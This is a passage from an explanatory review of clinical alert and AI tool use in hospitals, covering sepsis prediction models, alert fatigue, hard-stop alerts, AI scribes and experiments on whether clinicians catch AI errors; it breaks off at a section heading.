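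The best-known example is a sepsis prediction score built into Epic Systems' medical records software. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version, released in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 6.6% of them. At an alert threshold of 6, the score's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity was 83%.

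In 1,000 such stays, 66 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 22 of them and misses 44. It also flags 159 (17%) of the 934 patients without sepsis. The positive predictive value is therefore 12% (22 of 181), so a clinician has to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Even correct alerts were not always useful, because clinicians had often already suspected sepsis. Only 7% of the sepsis patients both triggered an alert and had not been given antibiotics in time. For the other correct alerts, a doctor who dismissed the message and continued treatment did nothing wrong, although the log would show an override of a true alert.

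Sepsis alerts commonly have low positive predictive values. Earlier alerts in emergency departments had values from 5.8% to 54%, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which tested the first version of Epic's model at two county hospitals in Texas.

### What the second version changed

Epic released a new version in 2022. The original had used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors, so it partly detected what doctors already suspected. The new version uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

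Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency encounters in four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy at three hospitals around Boston, where it ran without showing clinicians its scores.

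| Site and version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence | PPV | Flagged patients per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 (2021) | 33% | 83% | 6.6% | 12% | 8 |
| Michigan, version 2 | 60% | 83% | 4.1% | 13% | 8 |
| Oregon, version 2 | 60% | 88% | 6.4% | 26% | 4 |
| Emory (Atlanta), version 2 | 60% | 94% | 3.5% | 25% | 4 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland), version 2 | 60% | 96% | 1.8% | 20% | 5 |
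| Tufts (Boston), version 2 | 62% | 88% | 3.3% | 14.5% | 7 |

On the same patients and at the same sensitivity, the new version of the model had a higher positive predictive value than the original, at 13% to 26% across the four systems compared with 7% to 14%. When the new model flagged a patient correctly, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test.

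Sepsis was rarer in Michigan's newer sample, so its two rows appear to show no progress. At the 2021 prevalence, the new version's positive predictive value there would have been about 20%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one included people who only visited the emergency department.

The 60% also somewhat overstates the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

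The table counts each patient once, but the software recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, so a clinician may see repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues therefore also calculated how many high scores a clinician would have to check to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours. The number ranged from 24 at Emory to 69 at Michigan. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found a positive predictive value of about 4% when they counted every prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

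Wong and colleagues recommend muting the alert for some hours after it fires, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, they found that it made the model nearly useless. A measure of how well the scores separate patients with and without sepsis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alert earlier, and the mute then silenced the later, correct alert. A hospital that tuned the model to its own patients might do better, but muting evidently does harm that a count of alerts does not reveal.

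Staff at some hospitals have acted on sepsis tools despite odds like these. But *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department whose first sepsis alert produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The team chose the replacement alert's threshold partly to keep that from happening again, and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, just under its target of 80%.

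### How doctors describe alert fatigue

Researchers have usually inferred alert fatigue from high override rates and fast clicks. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 20 junior doctors about it at ten Australian hospital sites in 2024 and 2025.

The doctors said they sometimes did not notice an alert at all, because it had become "part of the furniture". More often they recognised it from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. One compared this to whack-a-mole. Many did not consider this fatigue, since it took little effort and they believed they knew what the alert contained. Long or ambiguous alerts did tire them, as did alerts they did not know how to answer. Some eventually began to dismiss those quickly as well, to save effort.

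These accounts make click times hard to interpret. A quick dismissal can come from a doctor who has stopped paying attention or from one who knows the alert well, and a slow response can mean careful thought or confusion. Doctors also said some alerts they routinely dismissed were still useful because they prompted a moment's thought, so a hospital that switched off every alert with a high override rate would lose a few useful ones.

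The number of alerts bothered the doctors mainly when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several came at once. One reported up to ten in a single encounter. Some had also watched colleagues click through alerts with visible annoyance, and junior doctors often followed their peers' example. When an alert went to the whole team, each member could assume that someone else would deal with it. Several doctors became more careful after making a mistake, but they tended to go back to clicking through alerts once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

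Newton and colleagues interviewed twenty doctors who volunteered from urban hospitals, so the study cannot show how common any of this is. They did not compare the interviews with logs, and as far as they knew, none of the doctors had used AI-based alerts. They suggest that more accurate alerts could create the opposite problem, with doctors accepting alerts automatically because they are usually right.

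### Forcing clinicians to comply

If clinicians dismiss warnings too readily, a hospital can make the warnings harder to dismiss. A "hard stop" blocks the order. In the terms used earlier, this makes advisory software close to default-acting, because the block stands unless the doctor finds another way to get the drug.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a near-hard-stop alert in a randomised trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert was meant to prevent patients from taking warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The team assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to receive the alert or to a control group working under the usual arrangements.

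A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This is a better measure than the click, because a doctor can cancel an order to clear the screen and then enter it again. Clinicians who received the stop alert responded successfully in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

By that measure the alert worked far better than usual practice. But the trial ended early because four patients in the hard-stop group had delayed treatment, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. A patient with a dangerous infection or a blood clot may need both drugs, with close monitoring, and the alert hindered doctors who had correctly judged that their patients did.

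The trial was designed to measure what clinicians ordered, not how many bleeds the alert prevented. Four delays might have been acceptable if the alert prevented many bleeds, but the results do not show whether it did. The trial does show that higher compliance does not by itself mean greater safety. When reviewers find that a large share of interaction overrides are appropriate, a stop that prevents overriding will block many good decisions along with the bad ones.

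Doctors who dislike a system enough may refuse it altogether. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles began to introduce electronic ordering in late 2002 and withdrew it in January 2003 after several hundred doctors objected, as Connolly reported in the Washington Post's *Cedars-Sinai Doctors Cling to Pen and Paper* (2005). They complained above all that entering orders took much longer than writing them by hand. Many were in private practice and could take their patients elsewhere, which gave them bargaining power that most hospital staff lack. English GPs were in a similar position when they defended their right to choose their own software.

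### Overrides as expert feedback

Most of this research treats overrides as a failure, either of the clinician or of the alert. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating them as expert advice. When a doctor sees a recommendation and does something else, the software learns that an expert preferred the second action for that patient. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers. Here a clinician makes the choice, and the patient's later health can show whether it was right.

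The paper lists its authors under a company, Altitude, and they developed the idea while working on a live system for managing chronic disease. They argue that a platform that records overrides from the start gains a compounding advantage over competitors, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They have not yet published results that test it.

Their scheme does not count every override equally. They sort overrides by cause:

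- the clinician knows something that is not in the record;
- the clinician has the same information and disagrees;
- the clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff to act;
- a local protocol requires something else;
- the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Each response then gets a weight, β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's estimated capability in that area, from 0 to 1. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a good but difficult treatment because they have never started a patient on it, and the other 15 accept it. A simple count would favor dropping the treatment. But if we invent values of 0.1 for β₀ and 1 for β₁, and capabilities of 0.2 for those who reject it and 0.9 for those who accept it, the rejections have a combined weight of 10.5 and the acceptances 15, so the software keeps recommending the treatment.

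The proposal deals less well with careless overrides. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who overrides a recommendation as having reviewed and weighed it. They discuss a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, and regard those acceptances as almost worthless. But none of their five causes covers a doctor who rejects a recommendation without reading it, as some of the Australian doctors said they did.

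The weighting would correct for part of this. The software estimates capability from how well its model predicts a clinician's choices, so someone who dismissed recommendations at random would soon get little weight. Shared habits are harder to detect. If most doctors on a ward dismiss the same warning by reflex, the model learns to predict the dismissal, and the software then rates those doctors as capable. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. That is more feasible for a diabetic patient whom a clinic sees for years than for a single alert on a busy ward, and even in the clinic it is hard to prove that one decision caused a later outcome.

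The studies of appropriateness suggest that software trained on overrides could learn doctors' mistakes. Reviewers agreed with 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts at Nanji and colleagues' hospital, so software that learned from those would have learned mostly sound decisions. But reviewers rejected about 70% of the outpatient kidney overrides, and software that learned from those might have stopped giving warnings that doctors should have heeded. Doctors could then no longer have corrected the mistake by accepting the warning, a danger that Singh and colleagues themselves describe. The kidney and duplicate-drug overrides look the same in a log, so reviewers had to read the patients' notes to tell them apart. In the kidney study, a sample of 289 was enough.

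## Use and non-use of AI tools in working hospitals

SHAKED is an AI tool that emergency doctors can open for advice about a patient. A team at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel, built it on several large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It uses the patient's history and test results to suggest diagnoses, treatments and scans. In a 2026 evaluation in Nature Medicine, reviewers found almost nothing wrong with its advice, but within four weeks doctors were using it much less.

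### The emergency tool that doctors stopped opening

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an evaluation covering 1,138 patients in two units of a busy emergency department. Doctors in one unit had the AI tool SHAKED, and doctors in the other worked as usual. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Use fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. With each additional hour on shift, a doctor's odds of opening the tool fell by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

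Suppose a doctor opens SHAKED for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5. If the odds fell by 28% every hour, the doctor would open it for about 29% of patients after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to exhaustion, which is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations. Late in a shift, a doctor may have more patients waiting or be finishing cases that are already diagnosed. Tiredness within a shift also doesn't easily explain a decline over four weeks, since doctors presumably began the last week's shifts about as rested as the first week's. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the tool rarely told them anything new.

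Some of the non-use looks like a choice. The odds of doctors using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63), so they had not given up on it altogether. As with the Summary Care Record, clinicians may often have had no need to open SHAKED.

SHAKED is advisory, and doctors did no visible harm by silently not using it. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but chance could explain the difference (P = 0.077). Low use also makes the comparison hard to interpret, because the tool could shorten only the consultations in which doctors opened it. If they had used it for half the patients, it would have had to save an average of nearly 19 minutes on those consultations to shorten the overall average by 9.4.

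The safety results offer limited reassurance. One inappropriate output in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The evaluation found no adverse events among 1,138 patients, but only one of the two units had the tool. Even if all the patients had been exposed to its advice, this result would not rule out a rate of about one in 380. The evaluation also can't show whether doctors catch SHAKED's errors, because the sample contained only one output that reviewers thought a doctor should have rejected.

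The developers describe larger benefits, saying the tool has cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist consultation by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), published when Rambam had been using it for six months. Time to admission is a different measure from length of stay, so these figures don't directly contradict the evaluation. But a hospital can shorten its waits for many reasons, and the evaluation at least had a second unit for comparison.

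*Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), published by the hospital's supporters at American Friends of Rambam, describes a young woman whose symptoms strongly suggested a stroke. SHAKED flagged that she had undergone a complex dental procedure two weeks earlier, and a specialist diagnosed acute gum inflammation, which spared her an emergency scan. The case shows what the tool can contribute when a doctor reads its output, but selected successes don't show how often that happens. Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who led the tool's development, also worries about overreliance, the opposite of non-use. Shelly told a conference covered in Shahaf's *בני אדם טועים יותר* (2026) that doctors' ability to reason without help could weaken.

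### Wide but light use at a Belgian hospital

Clinicians elsewhere have kept using AI for months. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, added a language-model assistant to its EHR. A clinician types a question about a patient, and the assistant answers from the patient's notes, letters from other hospitals, local procedures and medical literature. The hospital ran a one-month pilot with 28 senior doctors, then offered the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations with it. Of these users, 561 (54.6%) came back at least once a week.

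That is about 15 conversations per user in 23 weeks. Even if the 561 regular users had started every conversation, each would have averaged little more than one a week. Griot and colleagues also report a median of one conversation per user per day, which is possible only if they left out days when a person did not use the assistant.

A count of users can't be compared with SHAKED's percentages, because a hospital could have a thousand users and still conduct most consultations without AI. Figures from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya are easier to compare with SHAKED's. Clinicians there used a language-model tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (46.8%) over three months, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Use rose in nearly every clinic, and by the third month it exceeded 60% in seven of them but was about 41% in another. Use of such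 tools therefore doesn't always fall after the first weeks, and the workplace seems to matter as much as the type of software.

The hospital in Brussels asked doctors what they wanted before building its assistant. Most of their requests were for easier access to information, and that became the main use. Looking up specific facts accounted for 36.8% of conversations, summaries for 26.5%, drafting notes for 20.7% and help with clinical decisions for 11%. The assistant opened inside the EHR, and only when someone asked for it. Doctors from several specialties helped to design it and tested new versions before their colleagues received them. To keep patient data in the building, the hospital also bought a $400,000 server, which it uses for other projects too.

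The pattern of use may help explain why people came back. A clinician who needs a past test result has a reason to open the assistant, whereas one who already has a diagnosis in mind has less reason to open a tool that suggests diagnoses. The assistant lists its sources, many of which open with a click, so that clinicians can check an answer without searching the whole record. Griot and colleagues report how many conversations and ratings there were, but not how often anyone opened a source.

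Users rated a smaller share of answers after the pilot. The 28 pilot doctors had rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), but in the following five months users rated 190 answers, less than 1% of the total. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot doctors were unusually keen volunteers who knew they were being studied. An unrated answer may have been right, or the clinician may have been too busy to rate it or may not have read it closely.

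The pilot doctors' comments show that some did check the assistant's answers. One noticed that it had wrongly attributed both parts of a patient's eye muscle operation to the same muscle, but still rated the answer positively. Another marked the statement that palliative care was under consideration for a patient as a hallucination (an invented fact). The statement was not in the record, but the doctor added that it was true. Counting errors by thumbs-down ratings would have missed the first case and miscounted the second.

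During the pilot, users had 73 conversations with the assistant to draft notes, but nobody rated any of the notes. Of the assistant's outputs, notes are the closest to default-acting AI. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, and ratings alone would give this hospital very little information for doing so. Griot and colleagues question whether continuous human supervision is feasible once an assistant is in routine use, and suggest checking samples of conversations instead.

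### Building a workflow around the tool

A tool that works well in a laboratory can have problems in a clinic, as Google found with one of the first deep-learning systems to enter routine care. The system examined photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at clinics in Thailand.

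In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no darkened room for taking the photographs. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital on another day. This frustrated nurses who could see that the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they thought an unnecessary trip would be a hardship. A low rate of use at those clinics would have been weak evidence of the quality of the system's diagnoses.

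Two American sepsis tools had better results, and both had considerable organisational support. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Bayesian Health now sells. TREWS scans patients' electronic records and alerts clinicians when sepsis looks likely. In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), Henry, Adams and colleagues examined how staff at five hospitals responded to it over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

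The second figure matters more for oversight because clinicians declined to confirm most of the alerts they evaluated, which makes it less likely that they were just clicking to clear the screen. The log doesn't record how carefully they considered each alert. For comparison, on a different measure, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary. The commentary attributes much of TREWS's better performance to the involvement of nurses and intensive care doctors in its design, but notes that the tools also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

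In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), 20 clinicians at a 285-bed hospital described working with TREWS. They saw it as a partner and did not think it had taken over their judgement. Few understood machine learning in depth. They trusted the tool because they had experience with it, experts they respected endorsed it, and they remained free to disagree with it. Clinicians who had stopped using a tool might have answered differently, and the paper lists Bayesian Health as an affiliation.

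In a study of more than 590,000 encounters, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared TREWS for sale, the first clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor.

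However, patients were not randomly assigned to a fast or slow response, which weakens the mortality comparison. Staff may have responded faster to patients with typical, treatable infections, or on shifts with enough staff to care for everyone properly. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but these probably did not include each nurse's workload at the time. If the hospital was better staffed when clinicians responded quickly, their patients would have done better even without the alert.

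Another trial, reported in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, tested a tool that flagged 2,906 ward patients as high-risk. Staff could choose whether to review a flagged patient's treatment. They reassessed or treated 1,409 of the flagged patients (48.4%) within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of these patients (about 15) and 2.07% of the rest (about 31).

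A patient who went into cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would have been counted as not reassessed. Patients who stayed well for longer had more time to be reassessed. With only about 46 arrests, a few such cases could account for much of the difference. The 48.4% is more useful as a measure of behaviour. When review was optional, staff did not reassess or treat more than half of the flagged patients within a day, though some of them may not have needed a change in care.

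Duke University Hospital took a different approach with its own sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch. It had nurses on the rapid response team, which goes to the bedside when a patient deteriorates, monitor the tool. A nurse followed the risk scores on a tablet, reviewed the record of any patient who seemed to be in danger, and called the emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat for sepsis. Two people therefore considered an output before it changed anyone's care, and the first was an expert with time set aside to do it.

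Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed 15 of the doctors and nurses involved. As with TREWS, most knew little about machine learning and judged the tool by their experience of it. The tablet was easy to use, and the nurses worked out their own ways of presenting a score to a busy doctor. Information did not always reach everyone who needed it, and some staff were unsure how the model or the wider process worked. The hospital paid for a skilled intermediary as well as the software, so the results might not hold at a hospital that installed only the software.

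Duke has since used a similar arrangement for patients on its wards. An earlier warning score had caused alarm fatigue there, so its replacement, which went live in May 2025, notifies one charge nurse on the response team. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the nurse receives 8.7 notifications a day and can snooze a patient's alerts for six hours. That number is manageable for someone whose job is to answer alerts. If the same alerts were spread among ward staff, each person would receive them so rarely that nobody might feel responsible for them.

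### Alerts that call the response team automatically

Eleven RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey use the Epic Deterioration Index, which calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes. When the score passes 60, the software sends a notification to the phones of the rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the hospitals had chosen to alert this team instead of the patient's main doctor or bedside nurse.

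Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software sends no notification about patients who already receive intensive or comfort care, or who have had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Rules like these reduce the burden on the team but can hide a second, genuine decline, much as the eight-hour mute in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation silenced later sepsis alerts.

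The call for help goes out by default, so nobody on the ward can keep the team from hearing about a patient by silently ignoring the score. The score remains advisory for treatment, which clinicians still decide after examining the patient.

In a study in NEJM AI, Nahass, Hanna and colleagues compared 23,132 high-risk patients before and after the change. In-hospital deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The share of stays in which the response team was called rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, without a significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

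A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of everything else that changed. The odds of death fell by 24% before the researchers adjusted for patients' risk and by 18% after, so part of the raw improvement reflected differences between the two groups of patients. There may have been other differences that the researchers could not measure. The health system was also completing its move to Epic's records while it developed the alerts. If staff began to record vital signs more often as they got used to the software, more patients with brief or mild problems could have crossed the threshold of 60. The death rate among "high-risk" patients would then have fallen even if the same number of people died.

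The size of the effect is another reason for caution. For every 1,000 high-risk stays, there were about 122 more with a call to the team and 45 fewer deaths. If the extra calls accounted for the whole reduction, they would have prevented more than one death for every three additional stays with a call, a remarkably large effect for a bedside visit. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic notifications, so hospitals that buy only the notifications shouldn't expect the same result.

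Even after the change, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no response team call. The suppression rules would explain some of these, and in others the team may have looked at the record and decided not to go. The published percentages don't separate these cases, so they can't show how often clinicians rejected a notification or whether they were right to.

An earlier study of the same index had a stronger design. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers four general medicine units at one academic hospital, where a high score alerted the nurse and doctor together and prompted them to discuss the patient. The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. A point or two on the score makes little difference to how sick a patient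 is, so the groups should be alike except for the alert.

Near the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of an escalation in care by about 10 percentage points (confidence interval about 1 to 20). An escalation meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. In New Jersey, more rapid response calls were a sign that the system was working, but here fewer calls counted as a benefit because the ward's own staff were supposed to act before a patient needed the team. A hospital therefore can't tell from the number of calls alone whether its alerts are helping. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and those with much higher scores may gain more or less.

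### Radiologists who looked at the AI and set it aside

Opening a tool or receiving its alert is only the first step of oversight. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied what radiologists did next in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists they observed used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age from X-rays.

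In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion, and the tools gave no reasons. This left radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgement. They spent time working out what the tool might have responded to in an image and compared that with what they had seen themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments did not investigate the differences or use the AI's results in their decisions.

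A usage log would have recorded an open tool and a completed report in every department. A radiologist who looks at a result and sets it aside without investigating is close to a silent non-user, but the hospital would count them as an AI user. Setting the result aside may be reasonable when the radiologist is more accurate than the tool or has no way to find out why they disagree. Even then, the patient gets one opinion when the hospital believes it has provided two. The lung cancer radiologists came closer to the oversight that policies describe, and they spent extra time on each scan to do so.

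### What an unedited note can show

AI-written notes raise the same problem in a more serious form, because the draft stands unless a clinician changes it. Software companies and hospitals can easily compare the draft with the signed version, but clinicians may have read some of the notes they signed unchanged.

A simplified example shows why this doesn't work. Suppose an ambient scribe drafts 1,000 notes, 100 of them contain an error that a doctor should correct, and doctors change only errors.

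| Doctors' practice | Errors corrected | Notes signed unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Read every note and catch every error | 100 | 90% |
| Read every note but catch half the errors | 50 | 95% |
| Read half the notes at random and catch every error in them | About 50 | About 95% |
| Read nothing | 0 | 100% |

Doctors who caught every error would still leave 90% of these notes untouched. If the figure were 95%, nobody could tell from the log whether doctors had read every note and missed half the errors or had read only half the notes. As scribes improve, the figures for careful and careless doctors will converge. With ten errors in 1,000 notes, careful doctors would leave 99% untouched and careless doctors 100%.

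Edits don't prove that a doctor reviewed the note carefully either. A doctor may rewrite the opening sentence to suit a personal style and never reach the wrong dose further down. Another may have corrected the draft during the consultation, before the software saved the version it later compares with the signed note, so those corrections don't show up as edits.

Time is a somewhat better guide to whether a doctor has read a note. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read, so a doctor who opened it for the first time and signed it six seconds later can't have read it all. But a note left open for two minutes may not have been read either, because the doctor could have been on the telephone. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues analysed logs from doctors who received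 AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. The doctors spent about a fifth more time reading and the same time replying. This is some evidence that they examined the drafts, and it helps explain why Griot and colleagues cite the study as finding no measurable reduction in workload.

Time savings are just as ambiguous. Griot and colleagues describe a scribe that Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, gave to more than 7,000 physicians. Those physicians spent about one minute less in the record per visit, which they could have saved by typing less, checking less, or both. Griot and colleagues knew of no studies measuring how scribes affect error rates or patient outcomes.

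To find out whether doctors are catching errors, a hospital has to know which drafts were wrong. It could compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations and count the remaining errors. If it also kept the original drafts, it could calculate the share of errors that doctors had removed. A low share would show that the check was failing, but the hospital would still have to ask or watch the doctors to learn whether they had read the notes.

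## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Experiments can measure how often clinicians catch AI errors, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

### How the experiments work

Clinicians in these experiments usually judge written cases or images, some with AI output and some without, and researchers deliberately include some wrong outputs. The measures that matter for oversight are the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject, which should be high, and the share of correct outputs they reject, which should be low.

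Suppose two doctors each review 100 AI outputs, 20 of them wrong. The first rejects 15 of the wrong outputs and 8 of the correct ones. The second rejects 5 of the wrong outputs and 18 of the correct ones. Each has rejected 23 outputs, so their logged override rates would be identical, but the first doctor let through 5 errors and the second let through 15.

Some studies can't measure whether clinicians catch AI errors. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency doctors checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, but every AI output they saw was correct. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't be used to assess automation bias.

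A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI output might have made the same mistake without it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 doctors chose treatments for difficult sepsis cases. When they worked without AI, they picked the best option only 47.1% of the time. With cases this hard, some doctors would reach the same wrong answer as the AI on their own. Researchers can allow for this by recording each doctor's answer before showing the AI's, although a doctor who has committed to an answer may defend it more firmly.

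### Errors in drafted messages to patients

In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to check and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts (PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

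The errors varied in seriousness. One draft misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. Only five doctors noticed that error.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. In a log of edits, those doctors would appear to have reviewed the message.

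Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the same danger signs when writing their own replies. It was also small, and more than one in five drafts were faulty, probably a higher rate than doctors would see in practice. But fewer errors might not make review easier, since Biro and colleagues suggested that the many correct drafts had made the doctors less vigilant. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

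### Wrong advice about diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether doctors trained to use AI would notice its mistakes. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

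Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the difference on them was about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

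The trial had no group without AI, which makes the 14 points harder to interpret. Some doctors given a wrong recommendation may have missed a diagnosis they would have made on their own. Others may have been unable to make the diagnosis without the help that the comparison group received. Only the first kind of error is automation bias in the strict sense.

Dratsch and colleagues found larger effects when they asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.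 The 30% error rate in the last 40 suggestions is likely to be much higher than that of a tool in clinical use.

People may also defer to advice whether or not it comes from a machine. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). If that result holds generally, replacing the AI with a human adviser would not remove the problem.

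Clinicians who read the evidence correctly may still not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images on a standard scale of suspicion and then chose what to do next. Some had seen a wrong AI estimate of the patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases that they classified correctly despite the wrong estimate, they still chose the incorrect management that it implied. The reverse, a wrong classification followed by correct management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Some trainees may have treated the estimate as information about the patient beyond what the image showed.

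### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

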